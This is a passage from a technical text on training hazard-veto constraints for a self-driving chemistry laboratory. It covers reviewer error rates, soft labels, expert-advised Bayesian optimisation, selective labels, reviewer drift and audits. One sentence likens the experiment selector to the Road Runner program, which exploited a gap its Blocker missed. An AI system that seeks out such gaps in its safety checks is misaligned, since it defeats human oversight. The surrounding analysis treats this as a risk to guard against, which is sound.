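Hard labels discard the strength of the evidence. Under a majority rule, a proposal with two vetoes out of five gets the same label as one with none. To keep the difference, the laboratory uses soft labels, replacing *y*ᵢ in the loss with *h*ᵢ, the hazard probability it calculates from the votes and the reviewers' error rates. In the running example, two vetoes give a label of 11% and no vetoes give 0.006%.

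Tousi and DeSouza trained their model of corrupted quantum readings on probabilities of this kind. For software that accepts only yes-or-no labels, *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) suggests copying the examples. A proposal with a 0.8 probability of being hazardous becomes eight copies labelled hazardous and two labelled safe.

A simpler soft label is the share of reviewers who vetoed the experiment. Training the classifier on every vote as a separate example amounts to using this label. An experiment with a single veto gets a label of 20%, although the error rates imply only 0.28%.

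To compare these labels, suppose all 20 hazards in the running example occur among 100 reactions of one type, and the other 900 proposals contain none. A classifier that can distinguish the types, and has enough data, learns the average label for each:

| Label for each past proposal | Estimate for the harmless types | Estimate for the type that is 20% hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Any veto | 23% | 38% |
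| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 21% |
| Majority | 0.1% | 17% |
| Share of reviewers who vetoed | 5% | 18% |
| Hazard probability | 0.4% | 16% |

With a block threshold of 1%, the first, second and fourth kinds of label would make the constraint block every safe proposal, because the classifier learns how often reviewers object, which is more often than hazards occur. Applied directly to each proposal, the 2-of-5 rule blocked 2.3% of the safe ones. A classifier trained on that rule's labels gives every safe proposal an estimate of 2.3%, which is above the threshold, so the constraint blocks them all.

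The laboratory can correct the estimate if it knows how often the rule flags hazardous and safe proposals:

hazard probability = (estimate − false-block rate) / (detection rate − false-block rate)

For 2-of-5, this gives (0.212 − 0.023) / (0.969 − 0.023), or 20%, which is correct.

Majority labels do well in the table because all five reviewers can recognise these hazards. But a majority vote would label nearly 99% of the pressure hazards safe, so a classifier trained on those labels would learn almost nothing about pressure. The hazard probabilities give 16% instead of 20% because their calculation starts every proposal at the same 2% chance of being hazardous, whatever its type.

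### Estimating hazards and reliability together

Raykar and colleagues remove that last error by letting the starting probability depend on the description. They take the likelihood from the Dawid–Skene model and put *q*(*x*ᵢ) in place of the single prevalence π:

*L* = Πᵢ [*q*(*x*ᵢ)*H*ᵢ + (1 − *q*(*x*ᵢ))*S*ᵢ]

As before, *H*ᵢ is the probability of the votes on proposal *i* if the proposal is hazardous, and *S*ᵢ is their probability if it is safe. Each round of EM now updates each *h*ᵢ from the votes and the classifier, recalculates the reviewers' error rates, and retrains the classifier with the new *h*ᵢ as soft labels. Raykar and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, but any classifier that accepts soft labels would work.

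The description then works like an extra vote. If only one of five reviewers vetoes a reaction, the probability that it is hazardous is 3.4% when 20% of reactions of its type are hazardous, and 0.014% when 0.1% are. With a block threshold of 1%, the laboratory would block the first reaction and run the second. Without the description, both would get a probability of 0.28%.

Raykar and colleagues developed the method for radiologists who mark suspicious areas on medical images. They report that training the classifier and estimating the true labels together gave better results for both than estimating the labels first. They say their two main assumptions aren't quite true. Some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion, and nearly all of them spot an advanced cancer, so their votes aren't independent.

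The first of those problems involves the pressure specialist, whose colleagues veto sealed-vessel reactions no more often than other reactions. Their votes therefore provide little evidence for raising the joint model's hazard estimate for sealed-vessel reactions. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) notes that EM should estimate accurately if the starting labels are not far from the truth, but the majority labels for pressure hazards are very far from it. A laboratory can instead train a separate classifier for each type of hazard, using only the vetoes that cite it. A type with only one competent reviewer still needs evidence from outside the votes.

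A newer form of joint training skips the hidden labels and predicts the votes directly. For reviewer *j*, with sensitivity *s*ⱼ and false-veto rate *f*ⱼ, it calculates

P(reviewer *j* vetoes *x*) = *q*(*x*)*s*ⱼ + (1 − *q*(*x*))*f*ⱼ

and the loss is the average of −log(probability of the vote the reviewer actually cast). If *q* is 20%, a reviewer from the running example should veto 18% of the time. Training adjusts *q* and the reviewers' rates until the predictions fit the votes, and missing votes simply drop out of the average.

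Wullschleger and colleagues trained classifiers with a version of this loss in which the chance of a correct vote also depends on the item's difficulty. They compared it with other ways of learning from raw votes. Some methods beat majority labels on F1, a score that combines the share of positives a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. None significantly improved both F1 and calibration, and the methods with the best F1 seemed to have poorly calibrated probabilities, which is a serious drawback for a constraint with a 1% threshold.

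### One model for each reviewer

The laboratory can also train five models, each on one reviewer's votes. Model *j* uses the same cross-entropy loss, with reviewer *j*'s vote *v*ᵢⱼ as the label, and predicts *p*ⱼ(*x*), the probability that this reviewer would veto the experiment. The other reviewers can't outvote the specialist during training, because her model is trained only on her votes.

The difficulty comes when the laboratory combines the five predictions. An obvious formula is the probability that at least one reviewer would object, if they vote independently:

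1 − Πⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ(*x*))

For a safe experiment, each model should predict a 5% chance of a mistaken veto. The formula combines these five probabilities into 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The earlier formula for several types of hazard had the same form and was correct because each probability referred to a different danger, but here each 5% is the probability of a reviewer's mistake rather than of danger. If the laboratory compared the result with a 1% threshold, it would never run an experiment.

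It should first convert each prediction into an estimate of hazard, with the same correction as for the labels:

(*p*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ) / (*s*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)

A prediction of 5% then becomes zero. For sealed-vessel reactions, of which 10% have a pressure hazard and 2% a general one, the specialist's model would predict a 14.8% chance of a veto. Her sensitivity to pressure hazards is 0.90, so this converts to 11.5%. Each colleague's model would predict 6.3%, which converts to 2%.

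The highest of the five estimates is close to the true 12%, while the product formula gives 18% because it counts the same general hazards five times. But when the models are noisy, the highest of five estimates will usually be too high, and each model here learns from only one person's votes. The correction also needs each reviewer's error rates, so the laboratory still has to test its reviewers on proposals with known answers.

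### Rules that can only add objections

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a separate "annotator policy model" of each person or AI system that labels text as safe or unsafe. For one dataset, they used a language model to compile 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and recorded which of them appear in each text. Each annotator's model then learns which concepts lead that annotator to label a text unsafe.

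A model labels a text safe unless its concepts give enough reason to label it unsafe. One version adds up non-negative weights for the concepts in the text. The other labels a text unsafe if it matches any rule, and each rule requires one or more concepts. For example, a chemist's model might contain the rule "gas-forming reaction AND sealed vessel". No concept can make a text safer in either version, so a model can't learn that mentioning food makes a text harmless.

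That restriction suits chemistry less well, because dilution or venting makes some reactions safer. Oesterling and colleagues handle similar cases by defining both alternatives as concepts, such as "model complies" and "model refuses". A laboratory can likewise record "sealed vessel" and "vented vessel", so that the rule for gas applies only to sealed vessels.

The rule models matched 71% to 83% of the labels that five language models gave to new texts about drugs and weapons, and 91% of the dataset's original human labels. They were worse at finding the texts labeled unsafe, catching 47% to 78% of those the language models had labeled and 88% of those humans had labeled. On a second dataset, they caught only 48% to 62% of the texts labeled unsafe.

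For a constraint, the lower figures matter more. If the specialist catches 90% of pressure hazards and a model catches 47% to 78% of what she would veto, the model catches only about 42% to 70% of the hazards. The version with weights lets the laboratory lower the threshold to catch more hazards, but this also produces more false alarms.

The rules are easy to compare, however. Oesterling and colleagues had one language model label texts twice, once with instructions to treat weapons as safe and once with instructions to treat drugs as safe. They fitted a separate annotator model to each set of labels, and each model correctly showed which topic its labels ignored. In a set of 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people, the rules showed that some raters had mistakenly judged the user's message instead of the AI's reply. A laboratory could compare its reviewers' rules in the same way and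 might find, for example, that one reviewer's "safety" rules are mostly about expensive reagents.

The rules can also restore objections that a majority vote removed. Oesterling and colleagues trained one model on the majority's labels and others on the labels of demographic groups. Most groups had rules that flagged conversations the majority had labelled safe. Because a rule can only add a reason to label something unsafe, the outvoted groups' rules can be added unchanged to the majority's list. In a laboratory, the specialist's rule about gas in sealed vessels would be added to the rules most reviewers agree on.

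Oesterling and colleagues propose this but report no test of it. It could wrongly block many safe experiments, since each added rule can block an experiment alone, as a single veto can under the any-veto rule. If four reviewers' extra rules each wrongly flag a different 3% of safe experiments, the longer list blocks another 12% of them. The laboratory can reduce these false blocks by adding rules only from reviewers who have passed a test on the hazard, and by having someone read each rule before it is added.

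### When one veto bans too much

Suppose only one reviewer vetoes a peroxide reaction at 140 °C, and the veto is upheld on a second review. The records contain no other peroxide and no other reaction above 100 °C. A ban on all peroxides, a ban on all reactions above 100 °C, and a ban on only peroxides above 100 °C all fit these records perfectly.

A classifier may learn a mixture of the three. For example, it might give every reaction a score of −6, add 4 for a peroxide and 4 for a temperature above 100 °C, and convert the score into a probability of a veto with 1 / (1 + e^−score). An ordinary reaction then gets 0.25% and the vetoed one gets 88%, but a reaction with a peroxide at 60 °C gets 12%, as does one without a peroxide at 140 °C. With a 1% threshold, the constraint would therefore ban every reaction that uses a peroxide or runs above 100 °C, on the basis of a single veto.

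The laboratory can find out which ban the reviewers intend by asking them to vote on two neighbouring experiments, each of which changes one thing. The robot doesn't have to run either experiment.

| What the reviewers consider dangerous | Peroxide at 60 °C | Same reaction at 140 °C without the peroxide |
|---|---|---|
| Any peroxide | Veto | Approve |
| Any reaction above 100 °C | Approve | Veto |
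| Only a peroxide above 100 °C | Approve | Approve |

If the reviewers approve both neighbours, the laboratory can give the classifier a feature for the combination. With a score of 8 for "peroxide above 100 °C" and zero for either part alone, the predicted probability of a veto stays at 88% for the vetoed reaction and returns to 0.25% for both neighbours.

The reason on the review form can save some of this work. If the reviewer wrote that the peroxide might decompose at this temperature, and that she would accept the reaction below 80 °C, the laboratory already knows that the combination matters and which neighbour to ask about first. It can also restrict the classifier for this hazard to the features her reason mentions. With only one example, a classifier that uses every feature could just as well learn to predict the veto from the solvent or the chemist who proposed the reaction. However,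 a feature set that leaves out temperature would be too narrow, because the classifier could then only ban every peroxide or none.

If reviewers approve an experiment at 60 °C and veto it at 140 °C, the temperatures in between are undecided. A vote at 100 °C, followed by one at 80 or 120 °C, narrows the gap from 80 degrees to 20. Until then, the robot shouldn't run anything in the gap without a review. Where heat makes a hazard worse, the laboratory can also require that *q* never falls as temperature rises. Otherwise the constraint might allow the peroxide at 160 °C because nobody has voted on it there.

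A learned constraint can also forbid cases nobody has examined. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, had a program infer forbidden squares on a six-by-six grid from 20 simulated routes. Half the routes came from a traveller who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The program correctly marked the water as forbidden but also marked several ordinary squares that neither traveller had visited.

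The program learned only from routes, with no vetoes or approvals, so it had to guess why a square was empty. A laboratory has better data, but it would make the same mistake if it treated experiments that nobody has proposed as ones that nobody would allow. It should send them to reviewers instead.

### How the selector uses the constraint

Let *a*(*x*) be the acquisition score. With a hard limit, the selector picks

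the highest *a*(*x*) among experiments with *q*(*x*) ≤ *t*

where *t* is the block threshold. The softer method multiplies the score by the probability that the experiment is allowed, and picks

the highest *a*(*x*) × (1 − *q*(*x*))

As with the softer methods described earlier, a high enough score can outweigh the risk. Multiplying by 1 − *q* is the same as subtracting *q* × *a*(*x*), so the penalty for a hazard is only the value of the experiment itself. That penalty is reasonable when the worst outcome is a powder that doesn't dissolve, but far too low for a laboratory that considers a missed hazard as bad as 100 lost experiments. The two methods work well together if the laboratory multiplies the score by the probability that the experiment will work and sets a hard limit on the probability that it is hazardous. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a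 review, cites Anubis, a method for experiments whose feasibility limits are not known in advance.

A hard limit is only as reliable as the estimate of *q*. The selector searches for high scores, so it will tend to find experiments where that estimate is too low, much as the Road Runner program found the corner its Blocker didn't recognise. To guard against this, the laboratory can compare *t* with the top of the plausible range for *q* instead of the best estimate. If the best estimate is 0.5% but *q* could plausibly be 6%, the experiment goes to reviewers.

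Another precaution is to keep the selector close to experiments that people already trust. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* describes AntBO, an antibody-design program that searches only among sequences similar to ones known to be suitable for development. A laboratory could likewise limit the selector to a region around its approved experiments and widen that region as reviewers approve more. The selector would miss good experiments far outside the region, at least early in the campaign.

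### Learning from an expert's accept and reject labels

In *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024) developed a selector that learns from an expert who accepts or rejects its proposals. A rejection means that an experiment isn't worth trying and doesn't indicate whether it is dangerous, so it differs from a veto even though the setup closely resembles one with vetoes.

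The method fits two models. One predicts the experiment's result, *f*(*x*), which the selector wants to make as small as possible. The other represents the expert's opinion, *g*(*x*), and gives the probability of a rejection as 1 / (1 + e^−*g*(*x*)). At each step, the selector finds two candidates. The unadvised candidate has the lowest optimistic estimate of *f*. The advised candidate has the lowest value of

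optimistic estimate of *f* + λ × optimistic estimate of *g*

The weight λ rises when the advised candidate looks likely to be rejected and falls otherwise.

The selector uses the advised candidate only if it could still plausibly be the best and its result is uncertain enough to be worth learning. When the expert's opinion of it is also uncertain, the selector asks the expert and looks for another candidate if the expert rejects this one. When the opinion seems clear, the selector runs the experiment without asking. If the advised candidate fails either test, the selector runs the unadvised one, also without asking.

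Xu and colleagues prove two guarantees that hold with high probability under their assumptions. The handover guarantee limits how many questions the selector asks the expert. For commonly used models, this number grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the share of steps that involve a question shrinks toward zero. The no-harm guarantee limits regret, which is the total amount by which the results fall short of the best possible one. Even if the expert gives deliberately bad advice, this limit grows at the same rate as it would without advice, though it may be larger by a constant factor (1.25 at the default setting).

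In tests on a standard mathematical function, accurate simulated advice sped up the search. When the advice was random or deliberately wrong, the selector did about as well as one without advice. Xu and colleagues then recruited four lithium-ion battery specialists for four tasks in designing electrolytes, the materials that carry charge inside a battery. The specialists labelled 50 random designs for each task beforehand, and a model fitted to those labels supplied the later answers.

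On the two tasks with familiar materials, the method beat all the alternatives. On the two with new materials, the specialists' own choices of what to test did worse than random ones. The method gradually came to match the selector that received no advice. This is evidence that experts can be confidently wrong about new chemistry, and that a selector can recover from their advice.

Although four people took part, the algorithm uses a single opinion function, as if all the advice came from one expert. Xu and colleagues leave handling several experts to future work and suggest a majority vote, or adding up the experts' opinion functions, as simple starting points. With either method, the other experts could again outvote a specialist.

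### Why advice can fade and a safety veto should not

"Harm" in the no-harm guarantee means slower progress towards a good result. Suppose a reviewer rejects every reaction above 120 °C because the vessel might burst, and the best yield is at 150 °C. Judged by yield alone, her advice is bad. The guarantee protects the search from such advice, so the selector will tend to move towards 150 °C, and the regret doesn't account for a burst vessel. Xu and colleagues state that they don't treat the expert's belief as a constraint the selector must satisfy, because experts can be unreliable.

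Other methods reduce the expert's influence on a schedule. Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, combine a model of experimental results with a model of expert preferences, and give more weight to whichever is less uncertain. At step *t*, they increase the variance of the expert model by γ*t*² times the variance of the results model, where γ is a decay factor. If the two models would be equally uncertain at every step without this adjustment, the expert model's share of the weight is 1 / (2 + γ*t*²). With an illustrative γ of 0.01, that share falls from 50% at the start to 33% after 10 steps and below 4% after 50.

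This is sensible for advice about results, because the experts predict which experiments will give a high energy yield and each experiment measures that yield. After 50 measurements, the laboratory has better evidence than the experts' initial predictions. An expert also still chooses between an advised and an unadvised candidate at every step of the fusion method.

A safety veto doesn't get that kind of test, because the laboratory never runs the blocked reaction. Another 50 results from other experiments provide little evidence about whether its vessel would burst. Even runs of the same reaction without a burst can mislead. If a hazardous reaction bursts its vessel one time in ten, ten runs will pass without a burst 35% of the time. A constraint that weakened with every step would eventually lift the veto on the peroxide at 140 °C with no new evidence about peroxides.

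A veto should lose force only when someone has evidence about the hazard itself, such as a pressure measurement from a small-scale test, a change of vessel, or a mistake found in the reviewer's reasoning. The laboratory can give each veto a review date so that old mistakes don't last forever, but the veto should stay in force until somebody decides whether to lift it.

The laboratory can still use fading advice about yield inside the region that the safety constraint allows. With the method from Xu and colleagues, both the advised and the unadvised candidate would have to satisfy *q*(*x*) ≤ *t* before the selector could run either. As long as the allowed region stays fixed, the no-harm guarantee is then relative to the best experiment inside it, so a more productive reaction outside the region no longer counts against the reviewer who vetoed it.

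## Checking the constraint when vetoed experiments are never run

A burst vessel may reveal that the constraint wrongly allowed a reaction, but no result can reveal that it wrongly blocked one, because the experiment never runs. Safe runs of similar reactions are only weak evidence that a vetoed reaction would have been safe. For example, a reaction that ran safely at 80 °C could still be dangerous at the vetoed temperature of 90 °C, because a decomposition that releases gas may begin between the two.

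*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this problem. In its example, a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge grants bail, so the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample. Medicine has a similar problem when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites 1983 work on the resulting bias. For lending, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing a credit algorithm only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy for all applicants.

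The missing outcomes limit which rules a laboratory can compare. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls testing a lending model against the decisions of human loan officers. When the model and the officers disagreed, repayment records could show which decision was right only if the officers had approved the loan, because refused loans had no repayment records.

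In the running example, a laboratory that uses the 2-of-5 rule runs about 201 proposals that received only one veto. Before switching to the any-veto rule, it can check how many of them went wrong. A laboratory that began with the any-veto rule has run none of them, so its results are consistent with any number of hazards among them, from zero to 201. An estimate based on the reviewers' error rates is about 0.6, but the laboratory has no results that can confirm it.

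De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that statistical corrections often can't make up for missing outcomes. A common correction gives extra weight to cases with known outcomes that resemble the missing ones, but if the constraint blocks every peroxide, there are no peroxide runs to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing outcomes for cases on which experts consistently agree. For a laboratory, that could mean treating unanimous vetoes as confirmed hazards, although this would also label a safe experiment hazardous if every reviewer wrongly vetoed it.

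Differences between decision-makers can also help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that a case with no observed outcome under one decision-maker might have had one under another. If a laboratory assigns proposals to two panels at random, one panel may approve the kind of reaction that the other blocks, and the laboratory can observe the results. For serious hazards, however, those results would include accidents in experiments that the more lenient panel approved.

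### Why false blocks persist

Retraining on new results can make a false block worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay, but the lender's model approves only the 10% who have a certain feature. The lender sees outcomes only for these applicants, who all repay, so retraining gives the feature as much weight as the model allows. If the model were trained on everyone's outcomes, the best available weight would be zero.

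Valdrighi and colleagues suggest training on near-worst outcomes for rejected loan applicants, within a plausible range. A laboratory might assume, for example, that between 1% and 30% of its blocked reactions are hazardous. They prove a limit on how far each retrained model can be from the one that complete outcomes would give. This limit shrinks as the model rejects fewer cases or the range narrows. In a lending simulation, the method did almost as well as retraining with every outcome, but a laboratory would still need evidence for its range.

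Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied the same one-sided feedback as a game in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, report a guarantee from the group's later work. Suppose a program that always learns the truth would taste at most *M*₊ bad apples and discard at most *M*₋ good ones. Over *T* apples, a program that learns only by tasting can keep its expected number of mistakes to at most

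*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

In a laboratory, *M*₊ is the number of missed hazards and *M*₋ is the number of false blocks. If *M*₊ is 5 and *M*₋ is 4, the guarantee for 10,000 proposals weakens from at most 9 mistakes to at most 405.

The remedy is to taste some apples that look bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes a version that does this with probability √((*m* + 1)/*t*), where *m* is the number of mistakes and *t* the number of apples tasted so far. After 3 mistakes and 400 tastings, the program has a 10% chance of tasting an apple it would otherwise discard.

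An experiment selector also chooses which experiments to consider. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) prove in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* that this freedom can help. For some problems, the number of mistakes grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items, a rate that doesn't occur when someone else chooses the order. This result assumes that one of the learner's candidate rules fits every outcome. Without that assumption, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best rule grows at least roughly with the square root of the number of items in the worst case.

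These theories count tasting a bad apple and wasting a good one as one mistake each. Raman and colleagues mention a problem in which every item but one is good. A learner that tastes everything until it finds the bad item makes only one mistake, but in a laboratory that mistake could cause an explosion. A laboratory can borrow random testing, but it shouldn't run blocked experiments at full scale to learn their outcomes.

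### How reliability estimates go out of date

The constraint also changes what reviewers see by removing proposals like those they have already vetoed. They get fewer borderline cases, and the hazards that still reach them are likely to be unfamiliar. A sensitivity estimated in the first month may therefore be too high a year later, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

Reviewers may change too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and simulated baggage. When targets became rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", although their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. In some experiments the paper cites, the share of missed targets rose from 10% to 30–40%. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts,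 so publication bias may exaggerate the average shift.

The shift was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. A reviewer who keeps hearing that approved experiments ran safely could drift the same way. Without feedback, the drift might reverse. In some sorting tasks, people who rarely saw one category began to include milder cases in it, much as a reviewer might start vetoing reactions that release only a little gas. Most of the search experiments compared searches where about 50% of images contained a target with searches where 2% to 5% did, so we can't use them to predict what happens when hazards fall from 2% of proposals to 0.2%.

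Suppose the five reviewers in the running example become more reluctant to object, and each catches 50% of hazards. In the signal-detection model used earlier, their false-veto rate would fall from 5% to 1.5%. If 0.2% of proposals are hazardous, a proposal vetoed by exactly one reviewer has a 0.44% chance of being hazardous. A laboratory that updates the hazard rate but keeps the reviewers' old error rates would calculate 0.03%, about one-sixteenth of the correct figure.

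### Test proposals and repeats

The known-answer proposals that help fit the Dawid–Skene model can also serve as a regular check on reviewers. The laboratory can run them through the constraint too, provided it kept them out of the training data. If a reviewer's sensitivity is *s*, an estimate from *n* known hazards has a standard error of

√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

For a sensitivity of 0.70 and 50 hazards, the standard error is the 0.065 given earlier, which gives a 95% range of roughly 57% to 83%. Halving the error takes 200 hazards. If the laboratory compares two periods with 50 hazards each, a reviewer's measured sensitivity has to fall by about 18 percentage points before the change is clearly more than chance.

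Airports use a similar test called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), operators whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

Such tests can change the performance they measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for a T or an O among similar letters and added extra trials with known targets. The extra trials helped the students detect the real targets, but when every test used the same letter, detection of the other letter didn't improve. A laboratory that tests only for pressure hazards could improve its reviewers' attention to pressure, overestimate their general sensitivity and learn nothing about how well they detect toxic by-products. The laboratory needs test proposals for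 every hazard type.

It shouldn't rely on the tests to make reviewers better, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into simulated screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but increased false alarms.

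To check whether a reviewer is consistent, the laboratory resends an old proposal a few months later, with the details reworded and reordered. A different vote suggests a slip or a change in the reviewer's standards. Matching votes can both be wrong, since a chemist who doesn't know that a reaction gives off gas will approve it each time.

The repeats should come mostly from vetoed and borderline proposals. In the running example, each reviewer vetoes 6.3% of proposals. A reviewer who vetoed that share at random would still agree with their own earlier votes 88% of the time, because most votes would be approvals.

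### A fresh panel

A new panel can review a mix of blocked and allowed proposals, without knowing the earlier decisions or the reasons for them, to show how much those decisions depended on who was reviewing. In the running example, five new reviewers with the same error rates and the same any-veto rule would block only 29% of the proposals that the first panel blocked. Nearly all of the 71% they allowed would be safe.

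That calculation assumes the two panels make independent mistakes. If both panels have read the same mistaken warning about a reagent, the new panel will repeat the false blocks. It may also approve a dangerous experiment if only the first panel's specialist could recognise the hazard. The new panel should therefore include people from outside the laboratory and at least one specialist in each hazard type it checks.

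### Simulation and reduced-scale runs

A simulation can examine thousands of blocked experiments without danger. Even the ideal gas law is useful for the sealed vessel. If a reaction releases 0.01 mol of gas into 20 mL of free space at 25 °C, the pressure rises by about 12 bar. A veto because of pressure looks overcautious if the vessel can safely hold 30 bar and correct if it can hold only 5 bar. But if an impurity produces extra gas and nobody has modeled that reaction, the simulation will miss the same hazard as the reviewers.

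Only a physical test provides an outcome. Reviewers must separately approve even a small-scale run like the one suggested for second looks, which uses a hundredth of the reagents, because some gases are dangerous in tiny amounts. In the same vessel, the smaller reaction should raise the pressure by about 0.12 bar, which a suitable sensor can measure. This is much quicker than waiting for bursts, because ruling out the earlier example's one-in-ten burst rate with 95% confidence would take 29 full-scale runs without a burst.

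A reaction that overheats in a large flask may stay cool in a small test run. A flask of the same shape with a hundredth of the volume has 4.6 times as much surface per millilitre, so it loses heat faster.

If the laboratory tests only the blocked experiments its chemists want most, the results may not represent the others. It should also test a random sample of the blocked experiments that reviewers consider safe to run at small scale. If 45 of 60 sampled experiments are harmless, then about 75% of the blocks in the group sampled were probably false, with a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. This figure doesn't apply to all blocks, because the group excludes the most dangerous experiments.

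### Auditing approved experiments

To look for missed hazards, the laboratory can pick approved experiments at random and have specialists examine them more thoroughly than the original reviewers did. If *n* audits find no hazard, the 95% upper limit on the hazard rate *p* comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*. Finding no hazard in 300 audited approvals supports a rate below 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work at an hour each. If the laboratory finds one hazard in 300, the limit rises from 1% to 1.6%.

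In the original running example, about 0.06% of the experiments that the 2-of-5 rule allows are hazardous, and 300 audits are far too few to confirm a rate that low. They can still expose a larger failure. With the 20 pressure hazards added, about 1.8% of the allowed experiments are hazardous, and 300 audits would include at least one hazardous experiment 99.6% of the time.

The auditors must also recognise the hazard. If they catch only 70% of hazards, finding none in 300 audits supports an upper limit of about 1.4% on the hazard rate, and supporting a 1% limit takes about 430 audits with none found. Auditors who don't understand pressure could examine thousands of sealed-vessel reactions without finding the problem. If hazards are confined to a small group of experiments, it is better to audit that group separately, since a 1% average across all approvals could hide a much higher rate in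 sealed vessels.

### Revising the constraint during a long campaign

The laboratory should re-estimate its reviewers' reliability regularly, for example every quarter, using test proposals of similar difficulty each time. With 25 test hazards a quarter, the standard error for a sensitivity of 0.70 is 9.2 percentage points. Including older results, with their weight halved every six months, eventually gives the equivalent of about 146 hazards and reduces the standard error to 3.8 points, but the estimate will then be slow to reflect a sudden change. AI reviewers can retake the whole test after a change of model or prompt, before they vote again.

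New error rates should apply only to votes from the period they cover. If a reviewer became careless this spring, the laboratory shouldn't discount her careful vetoes from last year. It should recalculate the hazard probabilities for each period and then retrain the constraint.

New evidence about a hazard, such as an accident elsewhere, can be a reason to reconsider old approvals as well as old vetoes. The laboratory can search its records for decisions involving the same hazard type, reagents and vessel, and send them back to reviewers.

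The laboratory should name the people who may lift a veto for each type of hazard. The reviewer who cast the veto can withdraw it after seeing new evidence. If she still objects, two other qualified people with no stake in the experiment should have to agree to lift it, as in a second look. The record should include their names, the date, the evidence and exactly which experiments the decision covers. "Vessel tested to 60 bar, for reactions that release up to 0.01 mol of gas" is a much safer entry than "pressure problem solved". The original veto should stay in the record, marked as lifted, in case the new evidence turns out to be wrong.

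Lifting one veto can change the constraint's estimates for many other experiments. Before using a retrained constraint, the laboratory should run the old and new versions on the same list of candidate experiments. Reviewers should check any experiments that only the new version allows, because the old version has prevented the laboratory from getting results for them.

Several signs can suggest that the rule is too strict or too lax, but each has another possible explanation:

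| Sign | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh panel releases most blocked proposals | Too strict | The new panel lacks the right specialist |
| Randomly chosen blocked experiments prove harmless at small scale | Too strict | The hazard appears only at full scale |
| The constraint blocks nearly all of the selector's best candidates | Too strict | The best results require dangerous conditions |
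| The constraint allows known hazards | Too lax | The test proposals left out a detail that reveals the danger |
| Audits or near misses reveal hazards | Too lax | Equipment failed for an unrelated reason |
| Reviewers veto more of the proposals that the constraint allows | Too lax | Reviewers have begun objecting to milder risks |

A veto rate can fall for good or bad reasons. In the running example, if the selector improves until 0.2% of its proposals are hazardous, each reviewer's veto rate falls only from 6.3% to 5.1%, because most vetoes mistakenly block safe experiments. With the more reluctant reviewers, it would fall to 1.6%. A drop that large means that either reviewers are objecting less often to the same kinds of proposal or the proposals have become more obviously safe. Test proposals with known answers can help the laboratory find out which.
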